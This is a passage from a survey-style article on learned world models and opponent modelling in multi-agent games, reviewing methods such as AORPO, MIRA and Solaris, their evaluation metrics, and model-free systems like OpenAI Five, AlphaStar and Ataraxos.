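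The players' policies are all available during training, so Dyna-PSRO does not have to predict what an opponent would do in an imagined game, but its model needs every player's observations. Smith and Wellman also tried to fill in the payoff table with imagined games instead of real ones. Errors built up over the rollouts, so the resulting equilibria were quite inaccurate, and the model was good enough to train a policy but not to determine which of two policies was better.

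### A model of each opponent

Some agents cannot access the other players' policies and must learn them from observed play. *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduces AORPO, a method that gives each agent a model of the environment and a separate model of every other agent, whether teammate or rival. AORPO then trains the agent's policy on imagined rollouts.

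Some players are easier to predict than others, and the errors of the worst model can ruin a long rollout. AORPO therefore uses each model for a different number of steps. For a rollout of k steps, it uses the model of player j for

n = k × (smallest error of any player's model) / (error of j's model)

steps, rounded down. Suppose Ana imagines ten steps, and her models of Ben, Carla and Dev have errors of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. She uses Ben's model for all ten steps, Carla's for five and Dev's for two. After that, she sends the imagined state to the real Carla or Dev and asks what they would do there.

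Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on how far the imagined return can be from the real one. For one part of the bound, they multiply the error of each other player's model by one more than the number of steps that use the model, then add the results. With ten steps for everyone, this part is 11 × (0.05 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 3.85. With AORPO's steps, it is 11 × 0.05 + 6 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.75. The bound also includes terms for errors in the environment model and for changes in the players' policies since the data were collected.

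In three cooperative tasks, AORPO matched the performance of model-free methods with less interaction. It also made fewer queries to other agents than a version that always queried the real ones, because its policy learned faster. In Climb, a small two-player game where each player chooses a number, it converged to the game's only Nash equilibrium.

A teammate or training partner can tell Ana what it would do in an imagined position, but an opponent in a match has no reason to answer, or to answer truthfully. Without reliable answers, Ana has to rely on her model of Dev for the whole rollout or imagine only a couple of steps.

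### Rules written as code

A world model can be an ordinary computer program instead of a neural network. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a description of a game's rules and records of five games played at random. The language model then wrote a Python program to compute the legal moves, the next state, what each player sees, and the rewards. Automatic tests compared the program's output with the recorded games, and the language model corrected the code until every test passed or it ran out of attempts. A standard tree search then used the program to choose moves, running 1,000 simulations for each move.

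When players hide information, the search also needs a set of possible hidden states. The language model therefore wrote a second program that guesses a history consistent with what the player has seen. Tests can check each guess by running it through the game program and comparing the result with the real observations.

The researchers tested this on ten two-player games, including four they invented so that the language model could not have seen them before. In nine of the ten games, over 100 matches each, the search with the written code did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. In the five games without hidden information, it beat Gemini every time and played about as well as the same search with the real rules.

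Gin rummy, which has a complicated scoring procedure, was the main failure. After 500 attempts, the code predicted only 75% of the test transitions correctly. It still did well against Gemini, but mainly because Gemini played very badly.

The method needs less information than LAMIR or Dyna-PSRO. In one version of the experiment, the language model received only one player's observations and actions, and never the hidden cards, even after the games. The accuracy of the guessed histories on new games fell from 100% to 67% in a bargaining game and from 54% to 10% in gin rummy, but the program still matched or beat Gemini.

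Lehrach and colleagues measured win rates and payoffs, so the exploitability of these programs is unknown. Even with better code, the search is a likely weakness in games with hidden information, because it starts only from states that the player believes possible, while an equilibrium search has to cover the whole public state.

### When predicting an opponent pays off

A planner with a joint model has to supply the opponent's next action. How much predicting the opponent helps depends on the game, and Petran and Edelkamp (2027) measured this in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* Their agent has no world model. It learns a value for each action and receives a heatmap of where the opponent is probably heading.

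Two players collect food on an 11 by 11 grid and see only the cells near them. A sparse map has seven pieces of food spread out behind walls, and a dense map has five close together. Both maps are symmetric, so equally good players would each get half the food. A network produces the heatmap from the agent's past observations. After each game, every earlier step is labeled for training with the food that the opponent went on to reach.

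The agent trained against a "greedy" opponent, which heads for the nearest food unless it estimates that the agent is closer. It then played against a simpler forager that commits to a random piece of food, and a "tracker" that sees the whole map and tries to take the food nearest the agent. The baseline was an agent with the same network but no heatmap. Each agent trained three times per setting and played 1,000 test games per run.

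The table gives the heatmap agent's advantage on the sparse map, in pieces of food per game. For the last column, the researchers replaced the heatmap with zeros after training.

| Opponent | Cells visible in each direction | Advantage | Advantage with the heatmap zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2 | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Greedy | 5 | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Simple | 2 | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Simple | 5 | +0.52 | +0.28 |
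| Tracker | 2 | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | 5 | +0.02 | −0.10 |

Predictions helped against both foragers and made almost no difference against the tracker. A forager's goal is a place on the map, and its movements reveal which one. The tracker's goal depends on where the agent is, which the agent already knows. With only three runs per setting, the smaller differences are uncertain. For example, the advantage of 0.31 has a standard deviation of 0.31.

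In the runs that produced these figures, both agents learned from rewards up to three steps ahead. With one-step targets, the ordinary agent often trained badly, and the heatmap gave an advantage of between 0.52 and 1.50 pieces of food. Much of that advantage remained after the researchers set the heatmap to zero, so the extra input had mainly made training more stable. On the dense map, the advantage was small whenever the ordinary agent trained well, because a player who loses one piece of food can quickly reach another.

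Petran and Edelkamp make no claim about equilibrium play. None of the three opponents learns, and self-play did not converge in early experiments on a version of the game without fog. On the dense map, with wide vision, both agents collected slightly more than half of the food from the greedy opponent. An equilibrium opponent would have prevented this, so the result shows that the agents had learned to exploit the greedy opponent's habits.

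### Team against team

In all the matches above, each side was a single player. A test closer to Ana and Ben's match would have two teams that both learn, at least one of which plans or trains in a learned world model. Such a test may exist, but the closest published work lacks at least one of these features.

Football simulators are an obvious place to test world models against opponents. *Google Research Football* (2019) introduced a simulator for research on self-play, multi-agent learning and model-based learning. *Mingling Foresight with Imagination* (2022) used this simulator to test a team that learns with a latent model, but only in three short attacking drills, such as three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper. Built-in game AI controlled the defenders, as it does the enemies in SMAC.

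*World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) covers the full game, including building an economy and an army. A policy proposes an action, a world model predicts what the player will observe a short time later, and the policy then confirms or revises its choice. This avoids searching over the game's enormous number of actions. However, one program commands the whole army, so there are no teammates with different information.

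Extending LAMIR's method to teams would take a lot of computation. If each of four players had 20 latent vectors and 15 actions, a search one step ahead could involve 20⁴ × 15⁴ = 8.1 billion combinations, compared with 90,000 for two players. Treating each team as one player would not solve the problem unless teammates could talk privately during the game.

The closest work to a match against a learning team is about driving. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) uses one learned traffic model for both the car's planner and the vehicles around it. A coalition of other vehicles first learns to create dangerous situations for a fixed planner, and then the planner learns to handle them while the coalition stays fixed. Both stages use rollouts of the learned model, with several vehicles acting at once.

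The planner is a single agent, and this exchange has only one round. A new coalition trained against the improved planner might find other weaknesses. Dyna-PSRO deals with that problem by repeating the exchange and keeping the earlier opponents, but Smith and Wellman tested it only on games between individual players.

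## Prediction tests on recorded multiplayer play

Researchers have trained models on matches between two teams, but in studies that do not require an agent to win. They train a model on recordings of many matches and have it continue a match it has not seen. They then score the continuation on how real it looks, whether its players obey commands, or whether objects end up in the right places.

The usual measure of realism is a Fréchet distance. A separate network turns each frame into a list of numbers that describe its content, and the measure compares the distributions of these numbers in real and generated frames. For one number with a bell-shaped distribution, the measure is (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation, so zero means the two distributions match. One version (FID) applies to single frames and another (FVD) to short clips. Both compare whole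 sets, so shuffling the generated frames among matches would not change the FID. A low distance means the generated frames look like the game, but the ball may still be in the wrong place.

### One player's controls

*World and Human Action Models towards gameplay ideation* (Kanervisto, Bignell and colleagues, 2025) describes WHAM, a model trained on *Bleeding Edge*, a combat game with four players on each side. The game's studio supplied about 500,000 recordings of human play, totaling more than seven years, each containing one player's screen and controller inputs. The largest WHAM is a transformer with 1.6 billion parameters that predicts the next item in a sequence alternating between screen images and controller inputs. An image takes up 540 codes and a controller input 16, so the model's memory of 5,560 codes holds ten frames with their controller inputs, or one second of play.

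To test realism, Kanervisto and colleagues had WHAM generate video from the first second of 1,024 unseen recordings and the player's controller inputs for the rest of each roughly ten-second clip. Larger models with more training had a lower FVD. Two people rated one version's videos on whether the scenery stayed stable and the characters responded to the controller, and their ratings improved as FVD fell. In another test, WHAM generated the controller inputs too, and their distribution was close to that of human players.

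WHAM receives the controls of only one player, so it has to generate the behaviour of the other seven as part of the environment. In one test, researchers pasted extra characters into game images and let WHAM continue from there. When WHAM was given five edited frames, the new character was still present in 85% of the one-second videos. In one example, a pasted opponent began attacking the player. No control input directed the opponent, so the attack came from what WHAM had learned about how opponents behave.

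Kanervisto and colleagues interviewed 27 people who make games, then built WHAM to help game designers try out ideas. *Towards Data-Efficient, Real-Time World Models* (2026) describes WHAM-RT, a faster successor that models the same game and responds to a user in real time.

### Everyone's controls

In *MIRA*, Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026) gave their model every player's controls as input. They recorded about 83,000 matches, or 10,000 hours, of two-against-two *Rocket League*, in which cars play football in a walled arena. Each recording has four synchronised views and the keys that each player pressed. A separate copy of Nexto, a publicly available bot, drove each car.

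MIRA has 5 billion parameters. An encoder compresses each player's video into ten latent frames per second. The model stacks the four players' latent frames and predicts the next set from the last two seconds and all four players' key presses. This makes it a joint model, like the one that took both the tank's and the drone's actions as inputs. A decoder turns the latent frames back into video. One graphics card generates all four views at 20 frames per second, which is fast enough for people to play in a web browser.

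MIRA generates each frame from its own earlier frames, so errors could grow as they do in other rollouts. To prevent this, Hu and colleagues add a random amount of noise to every frame in training, which teaches the model to continue from imperfect frames. In tests with a smaller model, the FID after four seconds was 10.7 with this method and 32.5 with training on clean past frames. Over five minutes, the FID stayed about ten times as high with clean-frame training as with added noise. MIRA's image quality also held steady for five minutes, the longest period measured. The video still looks like *Rocket League* after that time, but it may no longer match the game that would really have followed.

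### Testing obedience and physics

Hu and colleagues therefore also measured whether the cars do what the players command. They trained a detector to watch 0.4 seconds of video and identify which of nine keys the player was pressing. For each key, they calculate

ratio = (detector's accuracy on generated video) / (detector's accuracy on reconstructed video)

The reconstructed video is a real clip that the encoder has compressed and the decoder has restored, so the detector's score on it shows how well the detector can do when the movements are correct. If the detector scores 0.80 on the reconstruction and 0.72 on the generated video, the ratio is 0.9. Dividing the scores cancels out most of the detector's mistakes. The ratio ranked models almost exactly as human judges did when they compared how well videos followed commands.

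A single-player model with 1 billion parameters had an average ratio of 0.91. It reproduced common commands almost perfectly and rare ones, such as driving in reverse, less well. Hu and colleagues measured the ratio only on single-player models, so it doesn't show whether the four-player model always attributes a command to the right car, a new difficulty that comes with several action streams. The ratio also measures only whether the car moves as commanded, not whether the ball then flies off in the right direction.

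Another test checks whether MIRA's internal activations encode the game's physical state. Hu and colleagues trained a small network on real matches to read the position, orientation and speed of the ball and all four cars from those activations. They then applied it to rollouts and compared its output with the recorded state of the game, which MIRA never receives.

In a comparison of model sizes using a simpler linear readout, the average error in the ball's position fell from 2,130 units for a model with 100 million parameters to 1,448 for one with 5 billion. A unit is one centimetre, so the best error is about 14 metres, in an arena of roughly 82 by 102 metres with a ball 1.8 metres wide. Some of this error may come from the readout, since a linear formula may not extract all the information in the activations. The larger models represent the ball better, but there is no evidence yet that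 MIRA places it accurately enough to plan a shot.

### Where MIRA fails

MIRA usually shows the correct clock and score, but it sometimes makes mistakes when they change. In one five-second rollout, the clock read 4:54, 4:53, 4:53, 4:54 and 4:53. A ball that nobody touches for a while tends to gain speed and roll towards a goal. The replay after a goal shows a different sequence from the one that led to it. Hu and colleagues attribute most of these failures to the model's two-second memory and to events that are rare in the recordings. For example, bots almost never leave a ball lying still.

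Some of these errors, which a viewer might hardly notice, would matter a great deal to a planner. A team that is one goal ahead with ten seconds left should defend, so an agent with the wrong clock or score could choose the wrong tactic. An agent trained in a model where untouched balls roll towards the goal might learn to wait for them, much as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller learned to rely on monsters that never fired.

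### Is it better to model all the players?

Hu and colleagues write that multiplayer models substantially outperform single-player ones because the extra views and actions reduce uncertainty, but their test of how to divide a fixed training budget gives a more mixed result.

Each multiplayer training step processes four views, so a multiplayer model gets only about a quarter as many steps from the same number of views. With 1.6 million views, a multiplayer model trained from scratch collapsed. Training on single views first and then on all four recovered most of the lost quality, but a model trained only on single views still produced slightly better images. With twice as many views, a multiplayer model trained adequately from scratch, with an FID of 9.9, and one that used a quarter of its views for single-view training reached 9.4, which was better than single-player training alone.

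The advantage of multiplayer training therefore depends on having enough computation. However, these scores measure only the image quality of one player's view, which leaves out much of what a joint model is for. In the single-player model's rollouts, cars that left the screen for too long often disappeared permanently, and sometimes a car merged into the ball. The multiplayer model largely avoided the disappearances, because a car outside one player's view may still be visible to another, and the researchers never saw it merge a car into the ball. They describe these failures but do not count them, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

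### When a player's actions are missing

MIRA can also run without some players' commands. In training, Hu and colleagues sometimes replace a player's actions with a marker meaning "absent", and the model has to predict the match anyway. When people play, MIRA then drives any car that nobody controls. In effect, the model supplies that player's policy. For a model that receives only Ana's action, a₁, the prediction is

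p(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ p(a₂, a₃, a₄ | s, a₁) × p(s′ | s, a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄)

where the sum runs over everything the other three players might do. The last factor describes how the game works and stays the same whoever is playing. The factor before it describes the habits of the people or bots in the recordings.

In the serving game, if the recorded opponents guard the right 80% of the time, a model that takes only Ana's controls as input will predict that she wins 80% of the points by serving left. It would predict the same against an opponent who always guards the left. If the model also takes the opponents' actions as input, a planner can at least use it to predict what happens when they guard the left.

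A player's own actions can cause a similar problem. Players of *Bleeding Edge* often retreat because of something that happened more than one second earlier, such as seeing an enemy. A model with a one-second memory could learn that enemies tend to appear after a retreat. If an agent then retreated for no reason, the model might generate an enemy.

Hu and colleagues compare MIRA's handling of uncontrolled cars to a theory of mind, an understanding of what others intend. But Nexto is the only bot in the recordings, so the model has learned how Nexto plays. Nexto performs about 390 actions per minute with little variation, while human players are slower and much more varied. An agent that trained with MIRA's uncontrolled cars as teammates and opponents would be practising with imitations of Nexto.

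These habits also affect cars that people control. In about 40 minutes of human play, Hu and colleagues counted roughly 80 boosts and 30 jumps that nobody had commanded. Nexto opens almost every match by boosting towards the ball, and MIRA sometimes reproduces that boost even when the player does nothing. The researchers recorded matches in which some cars acted at random or not at all, about 16% of the full collection, but left these out of training. Including them might help the model separate what a car can do from what Nexto usually does.

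Some evidence suggests that MIRA can also handle play that differs from its training data. The cars are always moving in the recordings, but when all the cars in a scene are stationary and nobody presses anything, the model keeps them still. The model also remained stable when people played it live.

### Consistency, more players and human matches

Several other projects address parts of the problem that MIRA leaves open. *Solaris* models two-player *Minecraft* and tests whether the two players' views of the same world agree. It was trained on 12.64 million frames of scripted bots building, fighting, traveling and mining together. A vision-language model judges the generated videos in five tests.

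| Test | What the judge checks | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Where one player appears to the other after moving | 68% |
| Grounding | Whether a player who turns away and back sees the partner again, while the partner keeps watching | 63% |
| Memory | The same, when both players turn away | 38% |
| Building | Whether one player sees what the other has built | 21% |
| Consistency | Whether players who turn to the same side see similar scenes, and players who turn to opposite sides see different ones | 71% |

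Solaris does worse when neither player can see the other, because it has no lasting record of the world outside their views. Once the players separate, their versions of the world begin to diverge. This would be a serious problem in a team game, where much of the planning depends on what teammates and opponents are doing out of sight. Like MIRA, Solaris had to be trained on single-player video first. Without that step, the building score fell to zero and the consistency score to about 50%.

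If every player's view exchanges information with every other view, this step takes about six times as much computation for ten players as for four. *Multics* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by grouping players by location and viewing direction. Players exchange detailed information within their group, and the groups share summaries. A model trained on four players from *Counter-Strike 2* also ran with six, eight and ten players without retraining.

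However, Multics receives every player's camera path as an input. In a first-person game, that path shows where the player goes, so the model does not have to predict, for example, whether a wall blocks the way. A planner could not supply these paths, because it has to predict where the players will end up.

*WorldCast* (2026) also models *Counter-Strike 2*. In its tests on whole rounds, it generates the views of three teammates while the other seven players follow their recorded movements, so those seven cannot react if one of the three does something new.

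MIRA's recordings come from a single bot. Those in *Esports World Model Dataset* (Ma, Gong and colleagues, 2026) come from matches between people, many of them professionals. The dataset covers 3,053 games and maps from *Counter-Strike 2*, *Dota 2* and *StarCraft II*, with about 4,880 hours of video if each player's view counts separately. By the same count, MIRA has 40,000 hours, about eight times as many.

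The *StarCraft II* recordings also list what each player could see at each moment. If two opponents can see the same unit, both records contain its position and health, but only its owner's record contains its orders. If a player saw an enemy building earlier but can no longer see it, that player's record marks it as remembered. With these labels, researchers can check whether two generated views differ because the players have different information or because the model generated inconsistent views. LAMIR's training also requires records of what each player saw.

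Ma and colleagues propose two uses for the data. One is a shared simulation in which people or programs control every player, as in MIRA. The other focuses on one player, while separate policies learned from human matches control the rest and a world model predicts the results of everyone's actions. Because this design models the players' habits separately from the rules of the game, researchers could replace an opponent without retraining the world model.

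### What good images can prove

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that papers on world models often claim more than their tests can support. It sorts the tests into levels, from level 0, which checks whether the video looks plausible, to level 7, which checks whether a policy improves by training in the model. Levels 0 to 3 mostly assess the generated video. Level 4 is often the first to test what happens when an agent intervenes, and levels 5 to 7 give the most direct evidence that a model is useful for decisions.

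Yu and colleagues' main reason is that models trained only on video predict what usually follows a situation, but planners need to know what would follow a different action. They write the first as P(future | history) and the second as P(future | history, do(actions)), where "do" means that someone imposes the actions instead of observing them. The argument applies only to models that are claimed to support decisions. Yu and colleagues accept that visual quality is a legitimate goal for a video generator, which would include WHAM, and that it can go along with usefulness in some settings.

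Results from MIRA and Solaris support their argument. When Hu and colleagues trained models on more hours of different matches with the same amount of computation, the FID stopped improving at around 50 hours, but the cars kept getting better at following commands. They also compared two models that predicted pixels directly. The one with the better FID (81 against 105) had cars that followed commands less well (a ratio of 0.49 against 0.61). In Solaris, one change to the last stage of training improved the FID in all five tests but lowered the judge's scores in three. For example, the share of movement videos judged correct fell from 79% to 68%.

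Large differences in visual quality are still informative. The pixel models produced far worse images than the latent model and were also much worse at following commands. Larger versions of MIRA produced better video and made smaller errors in the ball's position. A very poor FID is therefore a good reason to reject a model, but a small improvement in FID is weak evidence that the model has become more useful to an agent.

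MIRA's obedience ratio is more informative than an image score, but it still relies on the actions that players took in the recorded situation. Hu and colleagues' study with human judges is closer to an intervention. They applied the actions from one recording to the opening frame of another and asked people whether the cars followed the commands. An even more direct test would check whether the right team then scores.

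Agents' scores can also be misleading about the quality of their world models. In Lu and colleagues' Pong experiments, agents trained in imagination played well, although their models broke down when a different policy used them. Yu and colleagues therefore also want tests of whether a model ranks policies in the same order as the real environment and how easily a policy can exploit its errors. Luo and colleagues similarly distinguish a model's predictive quality from how well policies trained in it transfer to the real game.

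### From prediction to play

None of the experiments described here on WHAM, MIRA or Solaris trains an agent inside the model or uses the model to plan. Hu and colleagues hope their work will lead to models accurate enough to train and evaluate interacting agents, and *Solaris* lists multi-agent policies as a future direction.

MIRA would need several additions before an agent could plan with it. It does not predict rewards, so the agent would have to read the score from MIRA's images, where the score is sometimes wrong, or use a separate reward predictor. COMBO, which plans with a video model, uses another network to judge its progress. MIRA also takes all four players' views as input, which are available in centralised training but not in a match.

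Speed is another obstacle to planning during play. MIRA takes about 70 milliseconds to generate a tenth of a second of play, though that includes decoding images, which a planner might be able to skip. At that rate, the 50 simulations that MuZero runs for each Atari search would take 3.5 seconds if run one after another, while Nexto makes 15 decisions per second. Training in imagination is more practical because it can run before the match.

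Researchers could also test MIRA without training a new agent, by letting existing bots of known strength play each other inside the model and checking whether the stronger ones still win. But bots like Nexto need the exact state of the game, which MIRA does not output. They would have to play from a readout of that state, and the linear version misplaces the ball by about 14 metres.

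## Strong team-game systems built without a learned latent model

Programs have beaten strong human players at complex team games without a learned latent model like Dreamer's or MIRA's. These wins are the best reason to doubt that team strategy needs one.

### Self-play and nothing else

In Capture the Flag, two teams try to steal each other's flags. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents on a version built from the shooter *Quake III Arena*. Each agent's teammates and opponents came from the same group of 30, and every five-minute match used a new map. Each agent saw only its own screen. The agents had no model of the game or of the other players, and no way to talk. A win or loss is a weak signal after thousands of actions, so each agent also adjusted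 its own rewards for events such as picking up a flag.

On unfamiliar maps, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of human players. The agents reacted faster and aimed better, but they still won more often than people when Jaderberg and colleagues cut the agents' accuracy to a human level. To look for weaknesses, the researchers let two professional game testers, who could talk freely, practise for twelve hours against a fixed pair of agents. The testers won only 25% of the games.

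OpenAI Five played *Dota 2*, in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each player makes about 20,000 decisions, typically with at least 8,000 actions to choose from. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019) trained it with PPO, the model-free algorithm that DreamerV3 later beat on single-agent tasks. In training, it played 80% of its games against its current self and the rest against older versions. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, although more than 40% of those wins came because the human team quit. Twenty-nine teams found ways to beat it.

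The program could use only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written rules decided what the heroes bought. The teamwork was also easier than Ana and Ben's in one respect. Teammates in *Dota 2* share their vision, so the five copies of the network received nearly identical observations and rarely had to guess what a teammate could see.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the full game of *StarCraft II*, commanded a whole army without teammates against one opponent, choosing among about 10²⁶ actions at each step. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained it to imitate human players, then had it practise in a league of almost 900 programs, some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents. It finished above 99.8% of ranked human players. Vinyals and colleagues present the model-free approach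 as a way to avoid the problems that search has with imperfect models.

This approach still works well and now needs less compute. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a one-against-one strategy game with hidden information, using only wins and losses as rewards. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

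### Search with given rules

Other systems do look ahead during play, but with the real rules of the game. Cicero, a program from Meta, played *Diplomacy*, in which seven players negotiate in private, form alliances and often break them. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how it combined a language model with planning and reinforcement learning. Cicero inferred what the other players intended from its conversations with them, and wrote messages to further its own plans. The rules were known but the players' choices were not, so it used a learned model of how people play to predict them. In 40 games of an anonymous online league, it scored more than double the average of the human players. But its allies could turn on it at any time, so it never had a teammate in Ben's sense.

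In the board game Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces whose identities the opponent cannot see, which allows more than 10³³ arrangements. DeepMind (2022) reported that DeepNash, a model-free program trained with the RNaD algorithm that LAMIR later beat in Goofspiel, had reached an all-time top-three rank on a large online platform. DeepNash did not search. Its successor at the top of the game does. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, describe Ataraxos, which chooses each move in four stages:

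1. A belief network, trained on the program's own games, guesses the opponent's hidden pieces many times over.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays the game forward from these guesses, with its policy moving for both sides. A simulator that the researchers wrote by hand applies the rules.
3. A value network scores the positions reached, and the average becomes the value of the move.
4. The program shifts its policy towards the better moves and draws one at random.

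The last stage matters because a predictable player gives its pieces away. Suppose the policy attacks 60% of the time and waits 40%, and the search values these moves at 0.1 and 0.3. Multiplying each probability by e raised to twice the move's value, then rescaling, gives about 50% each. A search that simply took the best move would always wait. (The real update also pulls the policy slightly towards random play.)

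Ataraxos learns its policy, its values and its beliefs about hidden pieces, but not the rules. Its belief network estimates the current board rather than predicting the next one, as a world model would. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss, although he had 20 games to find a weakness and knew the program would not adapt.

Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques for dou dizhu, a card game in which two "peasants" with separate hidden hands play against a "landlord". Each peasant must act on its own information, so the game is closer to Ana and Ben's match than Stratego is. Their program beat the two leading earlier programs, and it too was given the rules.

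### Four language agents and a dragon

DreamerV3 collected diamonds in *Minecraft* but left open a larger goal, which the computer scientist Jeff Clune identified in *Scientific American* as killing the Ender Dragon, the game's final challenge. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports that four agents running this Google DeepMind language model have now done so. The agents took 27 hours and 14 minutes, wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

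Instead of pressing keys, each agent wrote a short JavaScript program, for example to walk somewhere and mine the iron there, and ran it through Mineflayer, a public library for *Minecraft* bots. It then read a text report of its position, health, inventory and any errors, rather than looking at a screen, and wrote the next program. The four agents talked through the game's chat and kept notes in a shared memory. Nobody assigned roles. Ten minutes in, one agent proposed a division of work, and another answered with a different plan within a minute.

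The agents planned in language and code. To find the underground portal that leads to the dragon, one agent threw two objects that fly towards it, recorded their paths from different places and calculated where the lines crossed. The calculated point was 43 metres from the portal room, 1.3 kilometres from the team's base. Shared notes also saved work. One agent found a fault in the crafting command, and the four agents used its workaround in 655 programs.

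The agents planned ahead inconsistently. Almost eight hours passed after the team opened the portal before one agent pointed out that crystals on nearby pillars kept healing the dragon.

The result comes from a single run on Easy difficulty, with no opposing team. The dragon and the monsters are part of the environment, like the enemies in SMAC. Mineflayer also reported which blocks lay behind solid rock, as well as the dragon's internal state. The run also doesn't show that the task needs a team. Faldor and colleagues cite a community project in which one Claude Opus 5 agent killed the dragon a month earlier, on Normal difficulty, with 37 ready-made tools for the game.

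*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how reliably language agents work together. It sets teams of 3 to 20 agents 100 tasks in an online role-playing game, such as mining ore, smelting it and forging swords. Agents have different skills, see only their own surroundings and coordinate by chat. The four main models were smaller or older than Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 3 Flash did best, finishing 52.0% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 finished 45.0% of them, while GPT-5 Mini managed 36.0% and DeepSeek R1-70B only 20.0%.

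| Set-up, with Gemini 3 Flash | Tasks finished |
|---|---|
| Random actions, no language model | 5.7% |
| Shared plan written by people, no communication | 17.6% |
| No communication | 22.9% |
| One agent in all the roles | 28.6% |
| Normal team with chat | 52.0% |
| One agent reads all messages and coordinates | 60.0% |

Communication clearly helped, and a fixed plan did not replace it because agents without chat could not repair the plan when something went wrong. The single agent may be better than its results suggest, since it gets one action per round while a team gets one per member.

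Stale or redundant information was the most common type of message error, at 37.7% of the total. Shu and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge what their teammates know or are doing. A model that predicts teammates, like the one in MATWM, addresses this problem, but nobody has tested whether adding one to an AgentWorld team helps.

### What a win can prove

OpenAI Five showed that a program can beat the best human team at a game as complex as *Dota 2* without a learned latent world model. It did not show that such a model would have been useless, because nobody trained a version of OpenAI Five with one for comparison.

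A win also doesn't show which parts of a system were responsible for it. Berner and colleagues say that they settled many details, some of them large, "without full ablations". They did run one informative comparison, training a new copy from scratch with the final design after ten months of repeatedly changing the original program and continuing its training. The new copy needed about a fifth of the original's computation and won over 98% of its games against it. The final design could therefore reach that strength without inheriting the old network, which no match against OG could have shown. But the researchers stress that they found this design only because of what they learned from the original run.

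The AlphaStar team ran smaller experiments that removed parts of the system one at a time. An agent trained without human data reached a rating of 149, one that only imitated people reached 936, and one that used human data in all the ways tested reached 1,540. Letting the value function see the opponent's side of the game during training raised the average win rate from 22% to 82%. None of these experiments added a world model.

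The Minecraft run has the same problem and a smaller sample. Faldor and colleagues write that it was their first launch, so they did not pick the best of many. But one success doesn't rule out a success rate as low as 5%.

### World models in disguise

Defenders of world models can argue that these programs have them anyway, inside their networks. Jaderberg and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They took 200 yes-or-no facts about the game, such as whether the agent had the flag or would soon be in the enemy base, and fitted simple formulas to predict each one from the agent's internal activations. The agents had not been trained to represent these facts. The formula for whether both flags were lying loose scored 91%, compared with 70% for an ordinary self-play agent and 50% for guessing. One neuron was active only when a teammate held the flag.

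I think the probe results are good evidence that the agent has something like a latent state, but weak evidence that it has a world model, which must also predict the results of different actions. A readout of "soon in the enemy base" may reflect only where the agent has already decided to go. The probes also don't show whether the agent uses the information. Researchers could test that by altering the activations so that the readout indicates a dropped flag, then checking whether the agent goes to fetch it.

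It is easier to argue that language agents have a world model. When one of the Minecraft players drowned with all twelve items that open the portal, two agents sent a third the exact spot and the minute at which the items would disappear. This was a correct prediction about the game. But if any correct prediction counted as a world model, every competent player would have one, and asking whether one helps would be pointless. The experiments with Dreamer teams and MAZero test something narrower, a separate model that an agent can run forward.

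### What stood in for the model

Learned models are meant to save experience or to replace rules that nobody can write down. The landmark systems had less need for one because they had plenty of experience, explicit rules, or both.

| System | Training experience | Rules used to look ahead in play |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag agents | 450,000 matches, over four years of play | None |
| OpenAI Five | Ten months, in batches of up to 109 hours of play | None |
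| AlphaStar | 971,000 human games, then 44 days with up to 192,000 matches at once | None |
| Generals.io agent | 260 billion steps | None |
| Ataraxos (Stratego) | 163 million games | Hand-written simulator |

The Generals.io figure comes from *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, a walkthrough of the project. One of OpenAI Five's largest batches held almost eight times as much play as the 14 hours that team world models get in total on an easy SMAC map. Using each piece of data two or three times could also halve OpenAI Five's speed of learning, whereas agents with world models need less experience largely because they reuse it.

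Berner and colleagues expect their method to work for two-team games that a computer can run in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies, and Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems with fast, accurate simulators. Where such a simulator exists, the evidence gives little reason to learn a model of the game. It is much less informative about robots, or about matches against people who will not play millions of games.

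This reply fits the Minecraft agents less well. Their game lasted 27 hours, while DreamerV3 played the equivalent of about 58 days to learn to find diamonds. But they used a language model that already knew a great deal about *Minecraft* and Mineflayer from its training data. AgentWorld gives an idea of how much such knowledge helps. Its agents normally receive documents describing recipes, monsters and where to find resources, and removing these cut Gemini 3 Flash's success rate on a set of 35 tasks from 54.3% to 29.4%. Written rules give these agents some of the information a learned model would provide, and in a game without a manual they would have to find the rules out by playing.

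## Why most tests have had one agent

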